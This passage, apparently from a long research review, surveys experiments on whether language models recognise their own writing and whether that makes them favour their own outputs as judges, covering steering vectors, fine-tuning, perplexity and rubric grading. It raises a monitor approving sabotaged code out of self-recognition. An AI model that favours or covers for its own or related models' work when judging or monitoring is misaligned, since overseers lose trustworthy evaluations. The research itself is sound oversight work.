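Bai and colleagues found little sign of such a hidden ability. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never said they had written a text, and the models that often said yes also claimed many texts they had not written. Still, a model may answer "no" out of caution as well as ignorance. In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" because claiming authorship without certainty seemed a bad idea.

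### Naming the author

The same researchers also gave each model a list of the ten candidates and asked which had written the text. Accuracy was between 10% and 11% for both text lengths, compared with 10% for random guessing. On the long texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning often linked high-quality writing with these families. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so its correct answers about its own texts are not evidence that it recognised them.

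A model may also fail to recognise its own writing because it wrongly excludes its own name from the list of candidate models. In one trace, GPT-5 ruled out "gpt-5", reasoning that OpenAI hadn't released it yet. Developers collect most of a model's training text before its release, so that text contains little or no writing labelled with the model's name.

More recent models are far better at naming the laboratory behind a text. For *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 laboratories. They asked five models to name the developer, family and version behind each text, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right laboratory for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon did so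 for about 98%. GPT-6.1 Sol was right for 58.8%, and it mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic whatever the text.

These models rarely identified the exact version. Opus 5.5 named it for about half of the texts by the three oldest models, but for none by the 24 models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 got one right out of 1,792. They usually named an older model from the same laboratory, which fits the idea that they learn these styles from labelled examples in their training data.

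The results therefore show that a Claude model can recognise text as Anthropic's, but not that it can recognise its own. That may be enough for a judge to favour other Claude models. However, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers of both models of training on Claude's outputs. A judge that favoured text resembling Claude's would favour those models too.

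One study reports a model's recognition of its own texts separately from its recognition of others'. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) tested a Claude model that had not been trained for the task on political analyses. Claude scored 70.4% on macro F1 and Llama scored about 24%, close to the chance level of 20%. Macro F1 is an average over authors that penalises both missed texts and false attributions. Claude identified 79.1% of its own texts, 62.2% of GPT's and 43.6% of Mistral's. The figure for its own texts would also rise if Claude often named itself as the author, regardless of who wrote the text.

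### Why the results conflict

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* varied the test while keeping the models the same. It covered 21 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.1, and text from four tasks: summaries, general conversation, code and answers to safety-related questions. To separate recognition from a preference for better text, the researchers used Elo ratings, which rank chatbots by people's votes in head-to-head comparisons. They fitted a line to each judge's results:

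$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha + \beta \times (\text{judge's rating} - \text{other model's rating})$$

The slope $\beta$ is how much a judge's accuracy rises as the other author gets weaker. When judges chose between two texts, it was about 15 percentage points per 100 Elo points. The intercept $\alpha$ is the accuracy the line predicts against an author with the same rating as the judge. The table gives $\alpha$ for five judges and for the average of all rated judges, using balanced accuracy for single texts.

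| Judge | Choosing between two texts | Yes or no on one text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0% | 45.9% |
| Average | 59.9% | 54.0% |

How well a model recognises its own writing depends on the test format and the task. Qwen appeared to recognise its own text well when tested with pairs, but barely at all when shown single texts. GPT-4.1 did better with single texts than with pairs. With single texts, Opus 4.1 did well on summaries, conversation and safety questions but much worse on code.

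Matching models by overall rating only partly removes the effect of quality, because two models with the same rating can differ a good deal at summarising. The researchers also didn't control for length or correctness. When they kept only pairs of models within 20 Elo points, some judges stayed above chance, but few comparisons were left. Some of the cues may also be crude. GPT-OSS 120B refused to answer most of the safety questions, and the researchers attribute its high score on single texts from that task to these refusals.

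Studies also disagree partly because they compare a model's writing with that of different authors. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, gave Llama 3 8B, a small chat model, pairs of texts from four datasets. It picked its own text over a human's in all four, and over other models' in three. But its texts were often longer than the alternatives, and it was using length as a cue. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, it lost most of its ability to tell its own texts from those of other chat models. It could still tell them from human texts, though usually less accurately than before. Studies that use human text for comparison are therefore more likely to report success than those that use text from similar chatbots.

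Length may be a partly fair cue, since a model that can use the fact that it writes long answers has some self-knowledge. The base model (the version before chat training) also used length on two of the datasets, but treated longer text as a sign that someone else had written it.

More text helps in some tests but not in others. In Desai's tests with human authors, Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 13.8% of stories under 500 words and 43.3% of those over 4,000 words. In Bai's yes-or-no test, however, accuracy was lower on the longer texts.

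### A direction for authorship in Llama 3 8B

Ackerman and Panickssery also studied the model's internals. They first showed a chat model single texts and asked whether it had written them. They compared the probability it gave to "Yes" for its own text with the probability for a human's, which cancels any general tendency to say yes. The chat model gave its own text the higher probability in 57.2% to 65.8% of cases on three datasets, and was no better than chance on the fourth. The base model was at chance on all four, which suggests that the chat model learned about its own writing during chat training. The chat model doesn't seem to have relied on predictability, since in most comparisons it would have done better by always claiming the text with the lower perplexity.

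As a language model reads, each layer adds to a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The researchers recorded these numbers while the model correctly judged 290 pairs of texts, one its own and one by a person. They took the average difference between the two cases and scaled it to length one:

$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{own}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{own}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other}} \rVert}$$

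Here $\bar{h}_{\text{own}}$ is the average for the model's own texts and $\bar{h}_{\text{other}}$ is the average for human texts. The researchers then removed the part of $v$ that reflected saying "Yes" rather than "No", or "I" rather than "he". When they mapped the remaining direction to tokens, one end corresponded to words such as "my" and "match", and the other to "their" and "different".

They then steered the model by adding multiples of $v$ to its residual stream as it ran. Without steering, the model claimed to have written roughly 35% of the texts that it hadn't. At the best settings, in layers 14 to 16, positive multiples made it claim every text and negative multiples made it deny every text. The same positive steering at layer 16 had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no question about names, so the direction isn't a general tendency to agree. Steering also worked when the researchers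 applied it only to the text being judged and not to the answer, which suggests that it changes how the model reads the text as well as what it says.

Llama 3 8B therefore represents something like "I wrote this", and that representation controls whether it claims authorship. The representation needn't be accurate, since the unsteered model was often wrong about authorship and the steered model claimed human texts as readily as its own.

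### Checking a text against an earlier intention

A model that has just written something may also have evidence from its own internal state before it wrote. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this with prefills, which are words that an experimenter puts into the model's reply. When Lindsey inserted an out-of-place "bread" and then asked about it, Claude Opus 4.1 said the word was an accident. He then reran the conversation with a pattern for the concept of bread added to the model's activations from just before the reply. This time the model said the word was intended. Because the visible text was the same, the model's answer must have depended on its earlier internal state. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable, and Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this one most strongly among the Claude models he tested.

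G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, traced a similar check in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but prefilled the start of its reply with "Haggis is". When asked, the model reported that someone else had written those words. The researchers then replaced its stored representation of the question with the one it forms for "Describe haggis". Before the swap, the probability of reporting a prefill was between 0.56 and 0.99 across five topics. Afterwards, it was below 0.01 for four of them and 0.16 for the fifth. The reverse swap made the model deny writing text it had written itself, for all eight topics tested.

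The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model judged the prefill. The model apparently compares the text with its intention only when it needs to report on the text.

This kind of evidence is available only within one conversation. A judge given a summary in a new prompt has no stored intention from when a copy of it wrote that summary. At most, it could compare the summary with what it would write now. Presenting text as the model's own earlier replies doesn't seem to help in general. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, judges averaged 59.8% with pairs and 51.6% with single texts in that format, after the adjustment for ratings.

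### From recognition to verdict

A text usually contains enough information to identify the model that wrote it. Trained classifiers identify the source model with high accuracy, according to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026). In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, a classifier built on the small model T5 had an F1 score of 94.5% even for Gemini, the hardest model to identify. Judges can learn to use this information. In Panickssery's study, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time after training on pairs from 500 articles. The weaker results from untrained models therefore reflect what those models report when asked, rather than a lack of evidence in the text.

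A model can also respond differently to its own text without reporting that it wrote it. G. and Lindsey had five models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and measured the uncertainty of each model's next-token predictions. Every model's predictions were least uncertain on its own answers. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion, but the base version of Llama 3.1 70B didn't show it.

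The researchers call this implicit recognition, but the model may just be responding to how unsurprising the text is. Their experiments show that unsurprising text makes a model more confident about what comes next, and a model's own text is usually unsurprising to it. They also found that the internal signal for surprise played no part in the model's reports of prefills. A judge could therefore deny having written a text and still process it differently from another writer's text.

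These results don't show whether models recognise their own writing while grading. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time when asked to. In grading, it is asked only which summary is better and isn't told who wrote either one, so it may never consider whether one is its own.

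## Does recognising its own text make a judge prefer it?

A judge can learn to recognise its own writing. Panickssery and colleagues proposed that judges prefer their own text partly because they recognise it.

There is a good case that it does, because recognition would explain several results with one cause. In one study of three models, GPT-4 was the best at recognising its own summaries and also favoured them most, with average self-preference scores of 0.705 on XSUM articles and 0.912 on CNN/DailyMail articles. Quality didn't seem to explain scores that high, since human annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose too. When other researchers later disguised judges' answers by changing a few words, the preference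 weakened. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes its results as broadly in line with the recognition hypothesis, because judges responded to whether a text was marked as their own.

### Training judges to recognise their own summaries

The main evidence comes from fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 articles from each of the two news datasets and used half for training and half for testing. Each training example contained an article and two summaries, one by the judge and one by a person or another model. The judge had to answer "1" or "2" to identify its own summary.

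The training penalised the judge by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct number. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the penalty from 0.69 to 0.11, so the judge learns to use whatever cues separate its own summaries from the others. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 this way, on one dataset at a time, and also tried training sets of 2 and 10 examples. They then asked each trained model, in separate questions, which summary of a test article it had written and which it preferred.

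The table shows GPT-3.5's scores on CNN/DailyMail. Each score is the average probability the model gave its own summary over both orders of presentation, so 0.5 means no recognition or no preference. The last five rows are control tasks.

| Training | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Recognition, 2 examples | 0.497 | 0.423 |
| Recognition, 10 examples | 0.587 | 0.487 |
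| Recognition, 500 articles | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Recognition, 500 XSUM articles | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Choosing the more readable summary | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Choosing the longer summary | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Choosing the summary with more vowels | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| Always answering "1" | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Answering at random | 0.500 | 0.501 |

Before training, GPT-3.5 could not recognise its own CNN/DailyMail summaries and slightly preferred the alternatives. After training on 500 articles, it recognised and preferred its own summaries almost every time. Its preference score rose roughly linearly with its recognition score. Training on XSUM, which has single-sentence summaries, also raised both scores on CNN/DailyMail, which has lists of short highlights, so what the model learned was not specific to one dataset.

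The results for Llama 2 are much weaker. The paper reports recognition above 90% for both models after training on 500 examples, but Llama 2's highest average score after this training was 0.793. Both figures could be right, because accuracy and average probability are different measures. Other Llama 2 figures do conflict. One version, trained on CNN/DailyMail to answer "1" every time, has a recognition score of 0.949 in one table, but in another table its choice changes with the order on nearly 98% of pairs. A pair can't average more than 0.75 if the choice changes, so these figures can't describe the same outputs. The evidence for a linear relationship comes mainly from GPT-3.5, and the researchers didn't report significance tests for it.

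### Could preference be causing recognition?

The line would look the same if preference caused recognition, since a model might first decide which summary is better and then claim it as its own. Panickssery and colleagues considered one version of this, in which the model recognises its summaries because they really are better. They asked judges to compare the fine-tuned models' summaries with those of the original models. Some training runs had damaged the models' writing, and in the worst cases the summaries contained only the characters "1" and "2". In the remaining runs, the average preference for the fine-tuned models' summaries was 0.46, slightly below an even 0.5. Only 22% of the combinations of judge and dataset gave a preference above 0.51.

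This makes it unlikely that the training raised both scores by improving the models' writing. But the paper's description suggests that the test used summaries written before training. If so, the training could not have changed their quality, and the check was hardly needed.

The check also doesn't rule out a more plausible version of reverse causation, in which a model uses its opinion of quality to guess authorship. The models that Davidson and colleagues tested seemed to do this, and a model can do it even if its summaries are no better than before. This may explain why GPT-4 scored highly on both questions before any training.

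Reverse causation explains the training results less well. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on authorship and never told it which summaries were better, yet its self-preference rose from 0.431 to 0.970. Something in the authorship training must have changed its answers about preference.

### What the control tasks show

The control tasks tested whether any fine-tuning would have the same effect. The researchers trained models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the more readable one by the Flesch-Kincaid formula. They trained others to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. These models fell on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference as the models trained on recognition.

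The result rules out the objection that fine-tuning always makes GPT-3.5 favour itself, since the versions trained on length and vowels came to strongly prefer the alternatives on CNN/DailyMail. Panickssery and colleagues read the shared line relating recognition to preference as support for their hypothesis, because whenever a task changed recognition, preference changed with it.

A model trained to compare lengths learns nothing about authorship. GPT-3.5's own summaries were probably shorter in most pairs. A model trained to pick the longer summary may have kept doing so when asked which summary it had written and which it preferred. That would produce low, nearly equal scores on both questions, and the model scored 0.169 and 0.188.

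The same thing could have happened with the recognition training. The questions all had almost the same wording and layout and required the answer "1" or "2". GPT-3.5 may have learned to pick a certain kind of summary whenever it saw two of them, largely regardless of the question. Its recognition and preference scores would then both measure this habit, so we would expect a straight-line relationship between them. To test this, researchers could ask the recognition-trained model an unrelated question, such as which summary has more vowels, and see whether it still picks its own.

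Some evidence already comes from a different format, in which the researchers also showed the trained models one summary at a time. The model answered yes or no for recognition and gave a rating from 1 to 5 for preference. A habit of choosing between two summaries should carry over less easily to these questions.

The results were mixed. After GPT-3.5 was trained on CNN/DailyMail, its recognition score against GPT-4's summaries rose from 0.493 to 0.721, but its preference score rose only from 0.492 to 0.494. Against human summaries, recognition rose from 0.518 to 0.888 and preference from 0.516 to 0.625. The preference scores are somewhat uncertain because the table that seems to hold them has the same caption as the recognition table. Ratings also compress the scale, since a model that gives its own summary 5 and the other 4 scores only 0.556. Still, a score of 0.494 means that GPT-3.5 did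 not prefer its own summaries to GPT-4's, despite the large gain in recognition.

The version trained and tested on XSUM behaved differently. Against human summaries, its recognition score rose from 0.581 to 0.778 and its preference score from 0.528 to 0.753. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the straight line, because the two questions had different answer formats and neither matched the training. But recognition brought a strong preference in one training run and little in the other, so recognition alone can't be enough to produce a strong preference.

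### Were the trained judges just more decisive?

Training also made the models more confident in their pairwise choices, and confidence alone can raise both the self-preference and self-recognition scores. Suppose a judge gives its own summary 0.6 on seven pairs and 0.4 on three, for an average of 0.54. If training pushes those values to 0.95 and 0.05, the average rises to 0.68. The judge appears to favour itself more, although its choice in every pair is the same.

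GPT-3.5 became more decisive after training, with the share of CNN/DailyMail pairs on which it gave the same preference in both orders rising from 48% to 97%. Before training, it consistently chose its own summary on 15.1% of pairs and the other on 33.2%. Greater decisiveness alone would have strengthened that preference for the other summary and pushed its score further below 0.5. Instead, training reversed the preference, and GPT-3.5 consistently chose its own summary on 95.5% of pairs and the other on 1.4%.

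Greater decisiveness may explain part of the rise on XSUM, where GPT-3.5 already chose its own summaries in 72% of its consistent verdicts before training. If it had become fully decisive and kept that split, its score would have been about 0.72, but the score after training was 0.898.

The objection is stronger when researchers compare models without this training. A weak judge that keeps changing its answer when the options are reordered will score near 0.5 on both questions, as Llama 2 did. A more decisive judge can score higher on both even if recognition doesn't influence its preferences.

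### When is a cue a confounder?

Recognition has to rely on something in the text, such as length, word choice or layout, so critics can always object that the judge may be responding to that cue rather than to authorship. In the first version of their paper, Panickssery and colleagues replied that such a cue need not count against their claim. If a model recognises its own text because it is wordy, then training the model to judge wordiness should raise both recognition and preference. Wordiness would then be part of how recognition works rather than a confounder (an outside factor that produces a misleading correlation).

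The reply holds if the judge notices that a summary is wordy, concludes that it wrote the summary, and scores it higher for that reason. But the judge might instead like wordy summaries whoever wrote them, and separately use wordiness to guess the author. Wordiness would then be a confounder, and the self-recognition and preference scores would still rise together. The reply is right that the control results don't refute the hypothesis, but they don't support it much either, because they fit both explanations.

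The two explanations can be distinguished by how the judge rates other authors' text. If the judge simply prefers wordy text, it should favour another model's wordy summary even when it correctly identifies that model as the author. If recognising its own text causes the preference, identifying the other author should remove the advantage. The researchers acknowledged that their experiments provided evidence for the causal hypothesis but did not fully validate it.

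Trained recognition may also differ from what happens in ordinary grading. GPT-3.5 could not pick out its own CNN/DailyMail summaries before training, so recognition is very unlikely to have affected its original verdicts on them. Training gave it a new ability, and the results show what can happen once a judge has that ability. The researchers didn't fine-tune GPT-4, so these results don't show whether it was using a similar ability. Later work with proxy responses also found no sign that GPT-4 favours its own inferior summaries on these datasets.

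### From a judge's ability to a single verdict

Panickssery and colleagues distinguish two versions of their hypothesis. The capability-level version is that judges that are better at recognising their own text favour it more. The example-level version is that a judge gives a particular text a higher score because it recognises that text as its own. The training experiment tests the capability-level version. When a monitor has just approved a piece of sabotaged code, we would want to know whether it did so because it recognised the code as its own, which is an example-level question.

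The researchers did check whether the two kinds of answer go together from one article to the next. They used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same items. Take any two articles. They are concordant if the article on which the judge is more confident that it wrote its summary is also the one on which it prefers its summary more strongly. They are discordant if the two orders disagree. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ articles, and no ties:

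$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

For example, suppose a judge's recognition confidence on three articles is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and its preference for its own summary is 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65. The first article is lowest on both measures, so it forms a concordant pair with each of the others. The second and third are ranked in opposite orders, so they form a discordant pair. This gives $\tau = (2 - 1)/3 = 0.33$. A value of 1 means the rankings match exactly, and 0 means they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on.

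Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 had a tau of 0.41 on XSUM, so the rankings agreed on about 70% of pairs of articles. After fine-tuning on 500 XSUM articles, its tau rose to 0.74. Tau was positive for every fine-tuned version of both models.

Llama 2, however, had a tau of 0.73 on XSUM before training, when its recognition score was only 0.514. It could barely recognise its own summaries, yet its answers about authorship and preference were more closely correlated than GPT-3.5's. Some other feature must have driven both answers, perhaps how good each summary looked. A high tau can therefore occur without real recognition. Training lowered Llama 2's tau on XSUM to between 0.58 and 0.68.

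### Disguising the judge's answers

A better test of single verdicts is to change a text so that the judge no longer recognises it, as Panickssery and colleagues suggested as a next step. Mahbub and Feng (2025) did this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each of five models chose an option and explained its choice. The models then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct, and the researchers kept only verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped. When the judge's own answer was wrong, the correlation between recognising it and preferring it was 0.63.

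The researchers then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Recognition fell, and judges chose their own wrong answers less often. Lower quality alone does not explain these drops. Thirty human annotators found no difference between the original and altered versions of 500 answers, and the judges reacted more strongly to changes in their own answers than to the same kind of changes in other models' answers.

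This is the best evidence that something specific to the judge's own wording affects individual verdicts, but it may not be recognition. The researchers chose synonym swaps partly because small edits change a text's perplexity most for the model that wrote it. The swaps therefore made the answers less predictable to the judge, and a judge that favours predictable text would have changed its verdicts in the same way.

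Recognition doesn't explain some of the detailed results well. Mistral-Small correctly identified its own answer only 8.3% of the time, yet it chose its own answer in about 73% of the cases where that answer was wrong. After the swaps, its recognition fell by 1.2 percentage points, and it chose its own wrong answer 6.7 points less often. In a similar test with restyled code, Llama-3.3-70B compared its answers with GPT-3.5's. On problems it had got wrong, its judging accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, while its recognition stayed at about 14%. The percentages imply that this result comes from only about 22 cases, but it shows that preference can change without any visible change in recognition.

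In a second experiment, each judge rewrote its rival's answer in its own words, so that both answers had the judge's style. Recognition and harmful self-preference both rose, although removing the stylistic cues should have lowered them. Mahbub and Feng think the judges were now choosing the answer they agreed with, both when asked which was better and when asked which was theirs. If so, the judges claimed an answer as their own because they agreed with it, and the link between recognition and preference does little to show which causes the other.

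### Steering the preference directly

Researchers can also change the judge's internal state without changing the text. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge and 1,000 XSUM articles. The judge compared its own summaries with GPT-3.5's without being told who wrote them. Three outside models decided which summary was better, and the researchers dropped verdicts that changed with the order of the summaries. The remaining verdicts fell into three groups: the judge wrongly chose its own summary, rightly chose its own, or rightly chose GPT-3.5's.

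The researchers then looked for a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they could add to the judge's residual stream to change its verdicts. One method starts from the difference between two averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i \in U} h_i - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} h_i$$

Here $B$ is a set of biased verdicts, $U$ is a set of unbiased ones, and $h_i$ is the residual stream at a chosen layer for verdict $i$. Adding $v$ moves the judge from its typical state when biased towards its typical state when unbiased. The second method starts with biased verdicts and takes only 20 steps to adjust a vector until adding it makes the judge choose the other summary.

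The table shows the share of verdicts each method reversed. A perfect correction would reverse all of those in the first column and none in the other two. For comparison, the last row shows ordinary fine-tuning on the outside models' verdicts.

| Method | Wrongly chose own | Rightly chose own | Rightly chose GPT-3.5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Learned vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
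| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Both vectors removed nearly all the verdicts labelled as biased, but they also overturned many correct ones. Suppose a judge chooses its own summary 100 times and is right 70 times. The averaged vector would correct about 29 of the 30 mistakes and overturn about 61 of the 70 correct verdicts. It seems to make the judge choose the other model's summary, whether or not that summary is better. This would be expected if the unbiased examples were mostly cases in which the judge had chosen GPT-3.5's summary, because the difference between the averages would then include which summary the judge chose.

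Even the 97% is doubtful. When people checked 283 of the outside models' verdicts, they agreed with 80.2% overall but with only 43.8% of those used to label the judge as biased. Because each verdict was a choice between two summaries, people sided with the judge more often than with the outside models in those cases, so many of the "corrections" may have made the verdicts worse.

Even if the labels were reliable and the vector removed only undeserved preference, that wouldn't show that recognition caused the preference. Barzdukas and colleagues built their vectors from differences between verdicts, so a vector could carry anything that varies with the verdict, including length, predictability, apparent quality or authorship. Verdicts seem to be steerable in this way more generally. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), adding a direction associated with biased scoring to a judge's normal state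 reproduced the bias, and subtracting it from a biased state returned the scores to near normal.

Ackerman and Panickssery studied a direction in Llama 3 8B that controls whether the model claims to have written a text. Deleting that direction at layer 16 cut the model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%. They did not test how steering with this direction affects the model's verdicts about quality.

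A direct test would combine the two approaches by applying the authorship direction to one of two summaries while the judge decides which is better. If the verdict moved towards that summary, a change in the judge's internal representation of authorship would have changed its preference. The test would need careful controls, because strengthening the direction might also make the summary seem friendlier. The texts that activated Ackerman and Panickssery's direction most strongly were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other end were unpleasant or technical.

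Steering can also change an answer through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 70B along a direction related to its uncertainty about the next token, using 20 of its own texts and 20 human ones. This changed how readily the model claimed authorship, but most of the effect came from steering the part of the prompt before the summary. Steering only the summary did not produce the same steady shift. The model's claims of authorship could therefore change without a change in how it processed the text.

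## Does low perplexity explain self-preference?

Mahbub and Feng's synonym swaps probably made a judge's answers less predictable to it as well as harder for it to recognise. If the familiarity explanation is right, self-preference fell because the answers became less predictable, and a judge would favour its own low-perplexity text even if it could not identify the text as its own.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri set out this view in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* and suggest that the preference for predictable text comes from training. Pretraining lowers a model's perplexity on a huge amount of text, and later training lowers it on the kind of dialogue that people want. Text that still has high perplexity is unlike most of what the model has read, and may concern a subject that the model doesn't fully understand. A judge therefore has some basis for marking such text down, but it will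 also mark down good writing that is merely unusual.

### Comparing judges with human voters

The researchers used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations. Each contains a user's question, answers from two models, and a human vote for one of the answers or a tie. Eight of the models that had written answers also served as judges: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six small open models (Koala, Dolly, StableLM, an OpenAssistant model and two sizes of Vicuna).

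To measure self-preference, the researchers borrowed a definition of fairness called equal opportunity. A loan-approval program meets it if creditworthy applicants from every group are equally likely to get a loan. For judges, the equivalent is:

$$\text{Bias} = P(Y'=1 \mid S=1, Y=1) - P(Y'=1 \mid S=0, Y=1)$$

The two answers are numbered 0 and 1. $Y$ is the answer people preferred, $Y'$ is the answer the judge chose, and $S$ is the answer the judge wrote. The first term is how often the judge agrees with people when they prefer its answer, and the second is how often it agrees when they prefer the other one. A score of 0 means no bias.

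GPT-4 had the highest score. It agreed with people on 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs in which people preferred its answer (0.945), but on only 118 of the 278 in which they preferred the other answer (0.425), a difference of 0.520. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also had clear biases. The other five models' scores were fairly close to zero, and three were negative.

An unbiased judge could get a bias score about as high as GPT-4's, because human voters make mistakes. Suppose GPT-4's answer really is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and people choose the worse answer 10% of the time. (Two such people would agree 82% of the time, close to the 81% that Zheng's group found among human experts.) People would vote against GPT-4 in 18 pairs, and 9 of those votes would be mistakes. A judge that always picked the better answer would agree with 81 of the 82 votes for GPT-4 but only 9 of the 18 against it, so its bias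 score would be 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49.

The test of familiarity doesn't depend on this score. The researchers calculated each answer's perplexity given the question, then grouped the pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. In each group, they compared how often the judge and people chose the first answer. For both Vicuna models, Koala and the OpenAssistant model, lower perplexity increased an answer's chance of being chosen more when the model was judging than when people were.

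They then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, these four judges were about as likely to choose an answer whether they or another model had written it. From this central finding, the researchers conclude that the essence of the bias lies in perplexity. Dolly and StableLM did not fit the pattern.

### What the correlation leaves open

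The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so their test of what causes the bias leaves out the judge that showed it most strongly. They added several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. But Chatbot Arena had no human votes on those models' own answers, so these results don't show that this tendency produces self-preference.

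The researchers themselves suggest that GPT-4 rewards answers that follow its own policies, such as stating a limitation first. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 simply gave a list. People preferred the list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. This explanation depends more on the judge and the writer sharing standards than on the judge preferring predictable text.

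The OpenAssistant model also fits the perplexity explanation poorly. It favoured predictable text more than people did and found its own answers more predictable than other models', yet its bias score was slightly negative. The score may be misleading, since mistaken votes lower it for a weak writer just as they raise it for a strong one. Even so, favouring low-perplexity text doesn't guarantee a high self-preference score.

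A correlation also can't show that perplexity itself affects the verdict. A tidy list of stock phrases may have low perplexity, but a judge may favor it because it is tidy. Comparing judges with people controls for features that both favor equally, but not for features that judges favor more than people do.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied a related preference, family preference, in which a judge favours answers from other models in its own family. They tried to measure how much of it goes along with predictability. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers to 194 prompts, giving 9,312 verdicts, and no judge graded its own outputs. For each family's answers, the researchers compared support from the same-family judge with support from the other three judges. Qwen answers, for example, got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and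 an average of 54.4% from the others. Across the four families, the average advantage was 6.7 percentage points.

Answers from a judge's own family were much easier for it to predict, with a typical perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for other families' answers. In a regression that controlled for quality, style and length, being from the judge's family multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.35. Controlling for the difference in predictability as well reduced this multiplier to 1.12. On the regression's log-odds scale, the family effect shrank by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

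Awuni and colleagues call the 61% descriptive and warn against treating it as the share of the preference that familiarity causes. Some common factor could make family answers both easier to predict and more appealing. They measured predictability on only the first 400 characters of each answer, so part of the remaining 0.116 may come from familiarity with the rest of the text.

### Grading against a rubric

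In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) directly tested whether familiarity explains self-preference. In rubric grading, the judge checks a text against one criterion at a time. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was a test that the code should pass. For IFEval, each was an instruction that a program can check, such as using no commas. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, has more subjective criteria, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five large models as the answer key.

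Twelve models wrote the outputs and judged them. The researchers first measured each judge's overestimation rate, which is the share of failed criteria that it wrongly marks as met. If $\mathcal{O}(J,G)$ is judge $J$'s rate for outputs by model $G$, and $\mathcal{S}_J$ is the set of models outside the judge's family, then:

$$\text{Self-preference ratio} = \frac{\mathcal{O}(J,J)}{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}_J|}\sum_{G \in \mathcal{S}_J} \mathcal{O}(J,G)}$$

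Qwen3-235B's own outputs failed 65 IFEval instructions, and it marked 52 of those (80%) as met. Its rate for unrelated models averaged 61.7%, so its ratio was 0.80 / 0.617 = 1.30. Dividing by the rate for other models removes general leniency, since a judge that is equally lenient towards all models has a ratio of 1.

GPT-5 had a ratio of 20.15 on LiveCodeBench. Its verdicts there were 97% accurate, so it rarely passed faulty code from others, and such a small denominator can make the ratio very large. But GPT-5's ratio mostly stayed well above 1 when the researchers compared outputs that were about equally hard to grade.

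To test familiarity, the researchers calculated the perplexity of all twelve models' outputs for each judge and sorted the outputs by perplexity into four equal groups. If low perplexity fully explained self-preference, the ratio within each group should be about 1. They also asked each judge whether it had written each output, and calculated separate ratios for its own outputs that it recognised and those it didn't. Both analyses needed open models, so they cover nine judges and again leave out the one with the largest bias, in this study GPT-5.

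The first column of figures in the results table is a simple average of the nine judges' separate ratios. It is only a rough baseline because the other columns may combine the judges differently.

| Task | Average, all outputs | Lowest-perplexity group | Recognised as own | Not recognised |
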